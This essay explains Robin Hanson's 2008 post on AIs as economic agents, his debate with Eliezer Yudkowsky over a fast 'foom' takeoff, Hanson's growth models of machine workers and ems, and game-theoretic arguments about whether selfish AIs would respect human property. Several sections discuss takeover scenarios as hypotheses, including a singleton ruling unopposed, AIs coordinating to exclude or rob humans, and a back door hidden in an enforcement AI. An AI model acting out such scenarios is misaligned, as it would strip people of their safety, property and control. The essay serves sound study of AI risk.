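# Robin Hanson's "Are AIs Homo Economicus?" and the market-based AI future

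## The 2008 post and the dispute behind it

In *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, a blog post of a few hundred words written on 9 December 2008, the economist Robin Hanson defended the use of ordinary economic models to forecast a world with advanced artificial intelligence. *Homo economicus*, or "economic man", is economists' name for an idealised person who has stable desires and always chooses what best serves them. According to Burrows (2015), in *How artificial intelligence is changing economic theory*, economists have built theory for about a century on the assumption that people choose rationally among their options. More recent theorists have taken account of psychology, social influence and emotion.

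Hanson claims that economists' idealised agents fit AIs about as well as they fit people, not that every AI will be selfish and rational. His wider picture of the AI future, in which a great many machine workers earn, trade and keep contracts, depends heavily on that comparison.

### The debate on Overcoming Bias

Hanson works at George Mason University, trained in physics and philosophy, and spent nine years as a computer researcher. His opponent, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is an AI theorist who studies how an AI might improve itself while keeping the goals its makers intended. In November and December 2008 they argued in a series of posts on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared, with guest posts from Carl Shulman and James Miller. They met for a live debate in 2011. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, later published the whole exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom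 Debate* (2013), including comments the two left on each other's posts.

Hanson and Yudkowsky use "foom" to mean a very fast rise in AI capability through self-improvement. A program that can rewrite its own code gets better at rewriting it, so each gain speeds up the next. Yudkowsky expected this to take weeks or hours and to end with something "way the hell smarter than anything else around", according to a passage quoted as his summary in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the pair's predictions. A foom is local if one system pulls far ahead of the others and non-local if many AIs improve together. A local foom could produce a singleton, a single agent or body powerful enough to rule the world unopposed.

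Both men thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that it would bring almost unprecedented risk. They split on the local foom. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%. People who study AI still disagree about explosions of this general kind. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that yields AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. (Theirs is a different event from Yudkowsky's, since nothing in it requires one system to leave the others behind.)

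Hanson expected a different technology, the brain emulation or "em", to come first. An em is a working computer copy of a particular human brain. He first called these "bots", then proposed "ems", which Yudkowsky accepted while asking what was wrong with "uploads". In Hanson's scenario, dozens of groups race to build ems, and the leader is hardly more than a year ahead of the next. One project starts selling ems once they cost well below the wages of a profession with members available to scan. Information leaks, rivals copy the work, and the gains spread through an economy of ems and their owners. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander writes that Hanson expected gradual change, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. That is fair about how widely the gains spread but a little misleading about pace, because Hanson guessed that the economy would double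 every week to month.

### Yudkowsky's complaint about black boxes

By early December each man distrusted the other's methods. Hanson relied on abstractions that growth economists had tested for decades, and he objected that no wider community had vetted the ones Yudkowsky had devised. Yudkowsky replied on 8 December in "True Sources of Disagreement", where he tried to identify what bothered him most. He wrote that Hanson's analyses were full of "little black boxes" that resembled humans, except that there were more of them and they cost less to build, teach and run. Hanson had described such a world for ems, and as far as Yudkowsky could tell, he had the same one in mind for AIs. To Yudkowsky, it looked like the present world with cheaper labour and faster growth, in which nobody enlarged the brains inside the boxes or redesigned their software.

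Yudkowsky had two reasons for wanting to open the boxes. Human neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors and pass signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so physics ought to allow a brain that thinks a million times faster. The brain's software came from evolution, which he considered a very stupid designer, and he saw no reason to think the software was any closer than the hardware to the limits of what is possible.

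He also argued that a headcount is a poor measure of thinking. Ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. A chimpanzee's brain has a quarter of the volume of a human's, but four chimpanzees together cannot think as well as one human. If he is right, an economist who models better AI as more or cheaper workers will get the wrong answer even when the rest of the model is sound.

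Hanson replied in the comments that he had explicitly discussed communities of faster ems. He added that employers don't care only about speed, since a company like Intel will trade a researcher's hours per week against salary and experience. He then asked the question that became the next day's post: since most people complain that economists ignore too much human detail, what *excess* human detail did Yudkowsky think they had kept?

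Hanson and Yudkowsky also looked for someone to judge their dispute. Hanson thought the thousands of specialists who had spent decades on models of growth were best placed to do so. Yudkowsky replied that those specialists had experience only with humans, and that he expected their norms to work only for humans. Hanson suggested a colleague, Garrett Jones, and Yudkowsky was interested but wanted to know whether Hanson had already discussed the issue with him. Technologists and economists still disagree. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) finds the two groups far apart even when they have an incentive to agree, and suggests that their starting beliefs may divide them more than their beliefs about AI.

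### The argument of 9 December

Hanson opens his post by quoting the complaint, using an ellipsis to join the black-box sentence to one from several pages later about prying the boxes open. The omitted text includes Yudkowsky's remark that the agents "aren't even any faster, let alone smarter". Without it, the quotation sounds more like a complaint that the agents are too human, which is the complaint Hanson mainly addresses.

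Hanson starts by observing that many people dislike economists' conclusions, including believers in peak oil and the gold standard and supporters of rent control and tariffs. They usually object that the models neglect relevant factors and make false assumptions. Hanson readily admits this. Economists use stark models, which leave out nearly all detail, because no one could work out the consequences of a model that included everything. Every model therefore omits something, and pointing this out is not enough to refute one. The useful question in each case is which omission or false assumption would mislead most.

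Physicists treat masses as points and surfaces as frictionless unless they have a reason not to. Economists likewise assume by default that people are identical, never die, don't mind risk, want material things for themselves, know all there is to know, never make mental mistakes, and can rely on every deal. When a question calls for it, economists relax these assumptions to study people who die, people who are altruistic or spiteful, and deals that might not hold. Doing this well requires knowing which details matter for the question.

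Given that list, the objection that these agents are too human seems odd, since critics normally complain that no human resembles them. Hanson concludes that, to a first approximation, an economist usually can't tell whether the agents in a model are AIs or people. The list may even fit software slightly better, since a program with backups comes closer to living forever than a person does.

### What Hanson would add for AIs

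Hanson did not consider the stark model of AIs final, and in two sentences he listed five features that a better model might include. He did not develop any of them. Other posts in Hanson and Yudkowsky explain part of the economics, and ordinary reasoning about prices suggests much of the rest.

Copying changes the supply of skill. A second human surgeon takes as long to train as the first, but an em or AI needs training only once, after which each copy costs little more than the hardware to run it. Hanson had already described an em labour market that works like the market for software, with millions of cheap copies of each expensively trained worker and near-subsistence pay, which just covers the cost of keeping the worker running. Copies also somewhat complicate the textbook assumption of identical agents, who still compete with one another. Carl Shulman argued that copies of one mind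 would form an unusually cohesive cartel because they begin with exactly the same aims. Hanson doubted this, pointing out that twins fight.

If an accident destroys an em that backed itself up this morning, the loss is some hardware and a few hours of memory, so dangerous work would presumably pay a much smaller wage premium. Hanson expected ems to be only mildly upset at death when other recent copies survived.

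If ems could run at different speeds, an employer could get a year of one em's thinking within a week by paying for more hardware. Meeting a deadline would then have a clearer market price than it does now. Hanson thought the fast ems would go to priority projects, including attempts to improve ems.

Ems and AIs share all of that. Hanson thought AIs might also buy and sell parts of their minds. An employer who wants a human skill has to hire the whole person, but a tradable mind part would have its own price and makers. A firm with a better part could profit by selling it to everyone, including its competitors, and then no single AI would keep the advantage for long.

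AIs might also reveal their minds to show that they are committed to an action or honest in a stated belief. Humans rely instead on collateral, reputation and courts, which are expensive and unreliable. A buyer who could inspect a seller's intentions would need less of all three, and some bargains that now fail for lack of trust would go through. Hanson cautions that self-deception might move into the process that produced the beliefs, so inspectors might want an audit trail of where the beliefs came from.

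Hanson ends the post by responding to Yudkowsky's earlier remark that an economy of genuinely selfish humans would fall apart or need vastly more policing. He replies that economists understand well enough how selfish creatures cooperate, and that a global economy could survive with somewhat more spending on police. He suspects this disagreement is why Yudkowsky fears even a non-local foom.

### The exchange beneath the post

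Yudkowsky concedes a large point in his comment when he writes that AIs "are more like economic agents than humans are." He goes further than Hanson did on the question in Hanson's title.

But Yudkowsky's concession begins with "Aside from that", and "that" refers to his main objection. An AI can expand its brain when it gets more hardware, and it can redesign its own software. Yudkowsky thought either change would increase capability much more steeply than making workers faster, let alone more numerous. Hanson's models did not include these steeper gains.

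Hanson answered that economists assume every kind of product can improve in cost and performance, and that they have many detailed models of how this happens. He thought more hardware and better software were among the mind parts that AIs could buy or sell. In his view, the two of them had been debating all along how easily anyone can improve these parts and how much a better part adds to what a mind can do.

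A reader on the blog enjoyed the irony of an economist being accused of too much humanity, but was not persuaded. The reader wrote that economists study actual human behaviour, and that a researcher has little to gain from a paper concluding that the profession's core values would not apply to other creatures. This is speculation about motives, but it bears on Hanson's trust in vetted models. Decades of vetting by people who study humans would remove mistakes about humans, but might do very little about mistakes that only show up with other minds.

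### Testing the argument

Hanson wins the narrow point. Models this bare can't be carrying much surplus human detail, and Yudkowsky never really says which details he means.

But a model can fit AIs and humans equally well and still leave out the factor that matters most for AIs. Treating a projectile as a point mass can predict where it will land, but not whether it will explode. Hanson's own test is which omission would mislead most *in this context*, and the context has changed. Human brains kept roughly the same size and design throughout the period from which economists draw their data, so leaving brain design out of a model did almost no harm. Once owners can enlarge and redesign the minds they own, that could become the model's most misleading omission. It could also turn out to matter little, and Yudkowsky still has to show that the curves are steep.

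Hanson's answer about product improvement gives the missing factor a place in the model. He doesn't estimate its size, and he more or less admits this when he says that its size is what they have been debating. The market in mind parts also has a difficulty, because a part has to be separable before anyone can sell it. In "Wrapping Up", a post from just before the black-box exchange, Hanson divides a system into "content", its small modular features, and "architecture", its most important and least modular ones. Trade in parts fits content well. But if AIs improve mainly through architecture, a project that finds a better one may have no separable part to sell and no wish to sell the whole, and then the market that was supposed to spread the gains would not exist.

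Yudkowsky's argument requires either many powerful architectural insights in close succession or very steep returns to bigger brains, and a local foom also requires one project to keep those gains to itself. Hanson considered a case in which twenty insights each double a system's power, and each gives it just enough of a boost to find the next. That would multiply its power by 2²⁰, or about a million, which Hanson called nowhere near enough. He reckoned that a takeover would need more than twenty orders of magnitude of growth, since the world has about 10¹⁰ people and the AI would start out far weaker than one of them. Yudkowsky did not accept that this had to happen in a week. He pictured some years of ordinary progress up to a critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI had nanotechnology. He thought that fixing the visible flaws in how people do science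 would by itself speed up the thinking part at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that he could see a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. His objection seems fair, because a list of flaws shows that there is room above the human level but is little evidence of how fast anyone could get there.

Hanson also has claims to prove, although he tends to write as if standard models win by default. His argument requires that content matter more than architecture, and that improvements leak to rivals faster than the leader can build on them. His evidence for the first claim is his impression that AI researchers kept rearranging a few recycled architectures in systems that had far too little content. That impression is informed, but it describes the field in 2008, when humans did the research, and the dispute is about what happens when AIs do it. Even if both claims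 are right, they show only that AIs will keep pace with each other. Yudkowsky had already told him that this was the easy part, and that it is much harder to argue that AIs as a group won't leave humans behind.

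## The economy Hanson expects machine workers to create

If AIs as a group can outwork people, it matters what people would live on. Hanson had worked on this question for years before the debate. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a working paper he dates to 2001, he changed a textbook model of economic growth just enough to let machines do jobs. He wanted the model to fit two points that seem to conflict: machines have mostly raised wages since the early nineteenth century, but a machine that could do any human job ought to lower them.

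### Why wages rise and then fall

In the simplest version, output Y depends on technology and three inputs:

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is every other kind of capital, from factories to education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input, so 1% more labour raises output by about α%. Hanson assumes they add up to less than one, so doubling every input less than doubles output. He splits labour into L = H + U, where H is human work and U is work by machines good enough to replace a human.

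In a competitive market, a unit of labour earns its marginal product (the extra output it adds), which here is αY/L. While machine workers cost too much to build, U is zero and the wage is α times output per person. Cheaper computers raise output and therefore wages, so machines at this stage complement people, as they mostly have so far.

Eventually the price of computers, P, falls far enough for machine workers to be worth building. Investors then shift money between ordinary computers and machine workers until both pay equally well. The owner of either one gives up interest on the purchase price, at a rate I, and loses money as computers get cheaper, at a rate c. A machine therefore has to earn (I + c)P a year, and a human who competes for the same job earns no more than that. Suppose interest is 5% and computer prices halve every two years, which makes c about 0.35. A machine worker that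 costs $100,000 must then earn about $40,000 a year. Two years later it costs $50,000, and the wage for the job, whoever does it, is about $20,000. In the model, wages can keep falling below what a human needs to survive.

Growth speeds up for a related reason. The labour force used to grow only as fast as the human population, but now it can grow as fast as investors buy machines. Hanson solves the model for steady growth at a constant interest rate, which gives

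g = (a + α′n + γ′c) / (1 − β − γ′)

where g is the growth rate of output, a is the growth rate of technology and n is the growth rate of the human population. The share of production that depends on human labour is α′, and the share that depends on computers is γ′. When machines learn to do human jobs, labour's share moves from α′ to γ′.

Hanson's example sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. Population grows 1.5% a year, technology improves 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years.

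| Who can do the work | α′ | γ′ | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines only complement people | 0.25 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machines can do every job | 0 | 0.27 | 45% | 18 months |
| Some jobs stay human-only | 0.05 | 0.22 | 31% | 27 months |

The tenfold jump between the first two rows has two causes. The numerator grows about fivefold because a quarter of production now depends on fast-improving computers instead of a slowly growing population. The denominator roughly halves because the economy can use its output to make more workers, who then help make still more.

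In the third row, customers still want some services from a real person, perhaps for the status. Wages for that work rise with world output, and growth slows by a fairly small amount.

People could also do well without any wages. If humans keep a fixed share of all capital, directly or through loans to machine workers, their income grows with the whole economy. In the example, the wage would fall to about a thirtieth of its starting level after ten years, while capital income per person would grow nearly eightyfold. The number of machine workers grows faster than output, however, so output per worker keeps shrinking. Hanson calls this Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until it uses up any gain in wealth.

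Real automation happens job by job, so Hanson also built a version of his model with a continuous range of jobs, in which computers first take those where people have the smallest advantage. The results still hold, and the change can still be quick. In one example, machines go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three quarters in four years. But human wages can keep rising if people's advantage in the last remaining jobs is large enough and grows fast enough as machines approach those jobs.

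Hanson calls his estimates conservative, and in some ways they are, since he assumes diminishing returns and lets technology improve no faster when the economy booms. But he also assumes that machines never wear out, that new ones appear as soon as someone pays for them, and that computer prices keep halving indefinitely, which all make the estimates less conservative. He also cited his own projection from historical trends, whose median had the economy starting to double every one to two years around 2025. He said the uncertainty was large, and no such shift had happened by the end of 2025.

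### From uploads to *The Age of Em*

The growth model includes little detail about the machine workers, but Hanson (1994) had already described them in *If Uploads Come First* as "uploads", his earlier word for ems. His example is an em who works as a contract lawyer and gets an offer to make a copy of herself. The copy can borrow the price of its brain and body and repay the loan from its wages. If she thinks its life would be worth living on what is left, she agrees, and she keeps agreeing to more copies until wages reach the lowest level she will accept. A few such lawyers are enough to lower pay for the whole profession, provided they can't conspire to keep it up. A large fraction of contract lawyers would end up being copies of the one willing to work for the least.

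Hanson expected this to change what workers want as well as what they earn. Uploads reluctant to copy themselves would become a shrinking share of the population, while those who copied themselves recklessly would run out of money. Selection would favour uploads who spend only on what makes them productive and who see losing a copy as something like forgetting a party after drinking too much.

People who never uploaded could stop working and still get richer, as long as they owned a good mix of assets. Hanson advised readers to prepare by buying mutual funds and real estate, or by finding ways to sell part of their future wages. This is sensible advice for people with savings, but the average gain doesn't help someone whose only real asset is the ability to work. Hanson admitted that many people might fail to diversify and then want politicians to fix the problem. He suggested taxing uploads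 and compensating the losers, though he doubted that governments would manage it well.

*The Age of Em*, Hanson's 2016 book, describes this world at length. Most ems crowd into a few hot cities, work mainly in virtual reality, and earn little more than they cost to run. The typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human, and many are short-lived copies made for one task. Biological humans live on their investments in the em economy. In his scenario, that economy doubles every month, so the whole era might last a year or two on the calendar but feel like millennia to the ems.

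### How fast could it grow?

The monthly figure comes from two rougher estimates, not from Hanson's growth model, which gave a doubling time of a little under six months even with his more aggressive parameters. The first estimate is based on 3D printers, some of which can print about half their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in about five weeks. The second is based on past jumps in growth rates, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. Another jump of similar size would give a doubling time of a week to a month.

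The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, called this the book's "single craziest claim". He said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. He expected hundreds of bottlenecks, such as zoning rules, natural resources, good locations, and crucial tasks that ems do badly and slow humans must do for them. He also argued that almost all fantastic claims are false, so this one starts with a probability near zero. But a farmer living before the industrial revolution could have used that second argument to rule it out.

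The bottlenecks are harder to dismiss. When a reader asked what the ems would be producing every month, Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mostly makes what its members need to survive, which for ems means computers, energy, cooling, structures and communication. Fewer things then have to double, but they still include power plants and buildings, and a self-copying printer does not speed up the construction of either by much.

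Yudkowsky thought Hanson's models left out the strongest source of growth. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post of 5 December 2008, he imagined chip researchers who are themselves uploads running on the chips they design. Let y be the total time those researchers have experienced. If chip speed grows exponentially with the time researchers spend thinking, and faster chips give them more thinking time per day, then

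dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

This reaches infinity at a finite date, C. The first doubling of speed takes eighteen months, the second nine, and the third four and a half, so the infinite series of doublings ends within three years. Yudkowsky knew that physics forbids this, and he called the scenario unrealistic. He meant it to show what happens when a process feeds back into its own speed. The scenario leaves out increasing intelligence, the part he cared about most, because its researchers only get faster.

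Hanson called the model "extremely stark" and said it lacked items found in even the simplest standard growth models. He defended stark models the following Tuesday, but this criticism passes his own test because he named the omission that misleads. In a real economy, dozens of factors speed each other up and the total still grows exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate. A model that includes only two of these factors and ignores diminishing returns can produce infinite growth.

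In a simpler equation, dy/dt = y^p, the exponent p represents the strength of the loop. If p is below one, y grows more slowly than exponentially. If p is exactly one, y grows exponentially, and if p is above one, y reaches infinity in finite time. Diminishing returns lower p, but not necessarily below one.

Hanson's own paper complicates his position. In one variant of his model, he let technology improve with production experience and chose parameters that reproduced the familiar sixteen-year doubling time. Shifting less than one percentage point of production from human labour to machines then cut the doubling time to thirteen months, and shifting a full point produced continual acceleration with no steady growth rate. He set this variant aside to stay conservative. Standard growth economics therefore doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's curve, and the two men's disagreement is about parameters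 that nobody had measured for an economy of machine workers.

A commenter named Jed, who had run an AI lab in Intel's process engineering area, offered some evidence. Yudkowsky had guessed that giving Intel's human engineers much better computers would barely change their pace. Jed thought progress was close to proportional to computing power, and that computers from ten years ahead might make chip design cycles hundreds of times faster. New manufacturing processes would speed up much less, because they needed physical experiments that would mostly take just as long. His account suggests that chip design already had a strong feedback loop while overall progress stayed roughly exponential, which supports Hanson's view.

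The philosopher Toby Ord reaches a related conclusion in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He finds that growth to infinity is harder to get than recent economic models suggest, because the time each pass through the loop takes must shrink rapidly towards zero. Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity.

When Hanson wrote his growth paper, he could find very little research on the subject. It is now mainstream enough for the National Bureau of Economic Research to publish a volume on it, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, edited by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2026). Much of the current work concerns bottlenecks like Caplan's. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese version of an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. The tasks that humans still do hold back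 the rest because humans improve slowly. If AI eventually automates nearly all of these weak links, Jones thinks annual growth could pass 5%, compared with about 2% per person in the United States over the past 150 years.

The jobs in Hanson's model also complement each other, but less strongly. In his equation, 1% more computing adds the same percentage to output no matter how scarce human work becomes, so plenty of cheap machines can make up for a few slow people. Machines can't do this in a weak-link economy, where a few human-only tasks could reduce growth far more than the third row of the table suggests.

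Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI capabilities are already exploding, but think economic growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. Their baseline is 4–5%. People in the AI industry often expect much more. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has spoken of 10–15%.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from an institute at Anthropic, presents three scenarios for 2030. In the most extreme, growth reaches 15%, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

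These figures don't directly contradict Hanson's 45%, which applies only once machines can do every job. But they suggest that getting there could take a long time, and that the economy might look fairly normal for much of it. Anton Korinek, who also leads research at Anthropic, thinks the change could come faster. In *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, Cole (2026) reports his warning that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years.

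### Why Hanson expects many projects and no ruler

All this assumes a market with many machine workers and many owners. Hanson expects a multipolar scenario, in which many AIs or groups hold power and none can rule the rest. He gave his main reason in "Shared AI Wins", a post from 6 December 2008. He observed that new technologies first appear in a wide variety of styles and then settle on a common design. Developers who share standards can also share improvements, and a loner who starts from scratch rarely beats an established group.

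Hanson was answering Yudkowsky's view that AIs would find it hard to trade what they know. Two AIs with different designs might each form a concept of an apple, but the concepts would in effect be written in different languages. Most AI projects in 2008 found it easier to redo the learning than to import what another project had learned. Hanson thought this was true of academics, who care more about papers than working systems, and that commercial developers would try much harder to be compatible. Rival projects could also buy shares in each other, so that losing the race would cost them less.

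In the post, Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Modern language models have come much closer to that than he allowed. But he also told Yudkowsky in the comments that AI would have to inherit large chunks of what humans already know, and language models do this by learning from an enormous body of human writing. Hanson was right that AI would need this content, but he overestimated how hard it would be to absorb. This probably weakens his case for trade between AIs, since a project that can learn from public text has less need to buy knowledge from its rivals, though those rivals can learn from the same text.

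In a May 2015 research proposal, filed with George Mason University's *Proposal Budget Summary*, Hanson asked for three years to analyse a world in which human-level AI comes from a steady accumulation of software tools. He planned to collect existing models of what software costs to write, test and adapt, apply them to AI, and work out the social consequences. He assumes a multipolar scenario, in which no one actor dominates, and assumes that costs and values follow patterns already seen in software. He also remarks that economics mainly studies situations with many independent actors. That makes economics a good tool for exploring this scenario, but it isn't evidence that the scenario will happen.

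### Would ems be market agents at all?

Another of Caplan's objections bears directly on *homo economicus*. Hanson predicts em behaviour largely by analogy with humans, yet says that nearly all ems will be copies of a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan asked why employers wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. He also expected owners to keep them as slaves. Hanson had argued that employers rarely use pain today because it motivates skilled workers poorly. Caplan replied that free workers would quit if employers used pain, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit, worked hard out of fear.

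Caplan guessed that all this made at least 90% of the book's details wrong, and Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan responded with 23 quotations and lowered his estimate to 80%. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside four of the quotations and counted seven of the other 19 as agreements. That left 12, or 63%, that Caplan considered wrong. Half of these remaining disagreements came from the single assumption that ems are robot-like.

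Hanson noted that, on that assumption, both men agree that competition will select the most productive combination of person, training and mental adjustment. He argued that the best evidence is therefore the most productive people we know of, and those he knew were nothing like robots. He had used dozens of articles on what makes workers productive but had never found one showing that docile workers or tortured slaves were more productive, and he asked Caplan for citations.

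This is a good reply about the present, but it applies less widely than Hanson suggests. The studies cover people who can quit, negotiate and enjoy what they earn. An owner who can copy, adjust and delete workers chooses under very different conditions, and may put less value on the traits that bring success in a free career. In his 1994 essay, Hanson expects lenders to seek out capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", which gives Caplan some support. But he also warns that treating uploads as property might be especially unwise, because sharply segregated groups are the ones that tend to revolt.

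Caplan's objection leaves the growth model almost unchanged, but it makes a great difference to the resulting society. Hanson writes that investors can recover the cost of a machine worker either by lending to it or by owning it, and the wage and growth equations are the same in both cases. But an em that owns nothing and wants only to obey is capital, and the self-interested agents in the market are its owners. Humans would then hold all the wealth, as Caplan expects. Hanson's free ems instead earn and save for themselves, and he estimates that the human share of income would slowly fall.

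## Would self-interested AIs keep the law and leave humans their property?

In Hanson's machine economy, people who can no longer earn a wage live on what they own. This works only if the machines keep respecting human ownership. Hanson gave his main reason for expecting them to do so in "Wrapping Up", a post of 7 December 2008, two days before he wrote about *homo economicus*.

People in small groups cooperate through evolved bonds. Those bonds have little effect among millions of strangers, who cooperate anyway. Hanson thinks they do so because they dislike risk, because their values clash mainly over resources that a fight would destroy, and because institutions such as property rights enforce deals that benefit both sides. Ems would rely on similar institutions. Hanson wrote that they would leave humans alive mainly because killing them would threaten the institutions that keep the peace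 among ems.

Yudkowsky objected in the comments that people keep agreements with trading partners partly out of a sense of honour, and that a global economy of imperfect minds needs this. He compared an economy of truly selfish humans to failed states where police stop buses to collect bribes, except that the truly selfish police would shoot the passengers and loot the bodies unless they expected more bribes later. He also thought AIs with no built-in concern for people would face only "a trivial coordination problem" in excluding slow, defenceless humans from the system, and would all gain hugely by it.

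Hanson replied that selfish humans would have to work harder to cooperate locally, where instinct now helps, but that large-scale cooperation would be just as easy because it depends on institutions. He thought AIs would want to preserve their institutions, and that it would be far from easy to exterminate humans without damaging those institutions. He also asked why Yudkowsky assumed an AI would be truly selfish just because nobody had explicitly designed it to be friendly.

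In a comment on Hanson's post of 9 December, Yudkowsky clarified that he had meant selfish minds with limited attention, which can't watch everyone who might betray them. An AI could monitor all its investments at once and inspect its advisers' source code. He expected selfish AIs to cooperate very well with each other, and he feared that they would leave humans out. Hanson's defence of selfish cooperation doesn't answer this fear, since by now both men accept that selfish AIs could cooperate.

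### What a repeated game can show

Economists often explain cooperation among selfish agents with a repeated game. Two AIs, A and B, trade every round, and each can keep the deal or cheat. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B keeps the deal | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the deal | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they meet only once, each does better by cheating whatever the other does, and both end up with 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose they keep meeting, and each keeps its deals until the other cheats, then cheats for ever after. Let δ be the weight an AI gives to the next round compared with this one. It can reflect impatience, or the chance that there will be no next round. Keeping the deal for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ), while cheating now is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Honesty pays at least as well if

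3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 0.5

So the game partly supports Hanson. Two entirely selfish AIs will keep their deals if the next round matters at least half as much as this one. If a court fines the first cheat one point, a third as much is enough.

But the threat works only because each AI can hurt the other by refusing to trade. A human who makes nothing the AIs want can't make that threat. The AIs could rob her and go on earning 3 a round from each other. Either "never cheat anyone" or "never cheat another AI" can be a stable rule, and the game gives no reason to expect the first.

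Hanson therefore needs a further premise, that robbing humans would weaken the AIs' own law. Suppose a robbery brings an AI a one-time gain of 5, but with probability p it destroys trust among the AIs, so that each gets 1 a round from then on instead of 3. The expected loss is 2pδ/(1 − δ). With δ at 0.9, the loss is 18p, so the robbery is worthwhile unless p is above about 28%. With δ at 0.99, a risk of about 2.5% is enough to deter it. A small risk would therefore be enough for patient AIs to leave humans alone, which considerably strengthens Hanson's argument. If p is zero, however, patience makes no difference.

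The value of p depends partly on how well AIs can read each other. An AI that robs humans gives weaker AIs a reason to worry if they can't see its intentions, but if they can, it could show them that it means them no harm. Hanson had suggested that AIs might reveal their minds to prove their honesty. This would make trade easier, but it would also remove one of the AIs' reasons to spare humans.

In *The case for AI property rights* (last revised in January 2026), Guive Assadi doubts that AIs will read each other so easily. He points out that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, which makes them more like brains than software with provable behaviour. Two AIs could jointly build a third to enforce a treaty, but one might hide a back door in it. Yudkowsky's remark about source code applies better to the AIs he hoped people would build than to the ones they have built.

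### How much would humans keep?

Hanson thinks humans would probably keep some property rights, but not everything the law might entitle them to. In "Two Visions of Heritage", also from 9 December, he imagines a few consortiums that own every word and concept and charge for each use. No such system exists, partly because nobody would enforce it. He expects that nobody would enforce a future system that gave most income to a few "ancients" either. But he thinks future people would probably enforce limited rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, to keep the peace among themselves. Even unproductive ancients would then get a tiny fraction of an enormous income, which would be plenty to live on.

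Yudkowsky asked Hanson to explain how a poor majority of AIs would reject the old legal system, including what they would be thinking. Hanson said he would consider writing a post about rebellion against legacies.

It was a good question, because Hanson wants AIs to be able to reject the largest human claims without undermining their own law, yet to be afraid to reject the rest. He could answer that governments often limit and tax property without destroying investors' trust. That's true, but it means the AIs decide which human claims are too large. Human claims would also start out very large, since humans own nearly everything when the em economy begins. A few billion idle owners living off trillions of workers on subsistence pay looks rather like the arrangement Hanson thinks nobody would enforce.

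He developed the case for modest claims in "Prefer Law to Values", a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias. He had asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they wanted, and most seemed to want weak, stupid, short-lived ones. About two dozen experts at a workshop were happy with powerful robots but thought it very important that they have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the main point. Someone who has to move to another country looks for people who will trade with them and won't rob them, rather than for short, sickly neighbours or the right answers to a survey of values. Someone retiring abroad cares less about whether the locals value their skills, but still wants low prices and safety from theft.

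Hanson thinks humans will be in the retiree's position once robots are vastly more capable than they are. Humans could have a long and prosperous future, provided the robots use the same law among themselves as they use with humans.

An AI that wanted people to flourish would do more for them than one that only respected their property. The practical argument for relying on law is that outsiders can check whether a powerful agent follows a simple rule much more easily than they can check what it values. But rules only help while someone is strong enough to enforce them, so this argument fails for a singleton, an AI with no rival strong enough to constrain it.

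The comparison with retirement also has a weakness, which Hanson partly admits when he says that natives of a democracy might worry about immigrants voting to overturn the law under which the natives prosper. AIs with enough political influence could do the same to humans by taxing land or idle wealth. A tax passed in the normal way would alarm other owners much less than a robbery would, so p would be low even if everyone obeyed the law.

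*Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson's later reply to the philosopher David Chalmers on Overcoming Bias, has more practical advice. He argues that peace among strangers depends on their ability to make commitments and monitor important acts, and requires little similarity between them. He therefore recommends that humans and robots live intermingled, so that many natural alliances include both, and that they use the same institutions with as few formal distinctions as possible. In terms of the game, this is advice on how to raise p. Seizing one group's savings without damaging the other's is hard if both sit in the same funds under the same contracts, but easy if humans hold a separate class of asset in a separate register.

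### Would the AIs fear being next?

A commenter on *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* thought it seemed like science fiction to assume that human property rights would last. Assadi, who works at a company that sells training environments to AI labs, has made the most direct recent attempt to show that they could last. He cites Hanson's 2009 post and assumes that humans no longer do any useful work.

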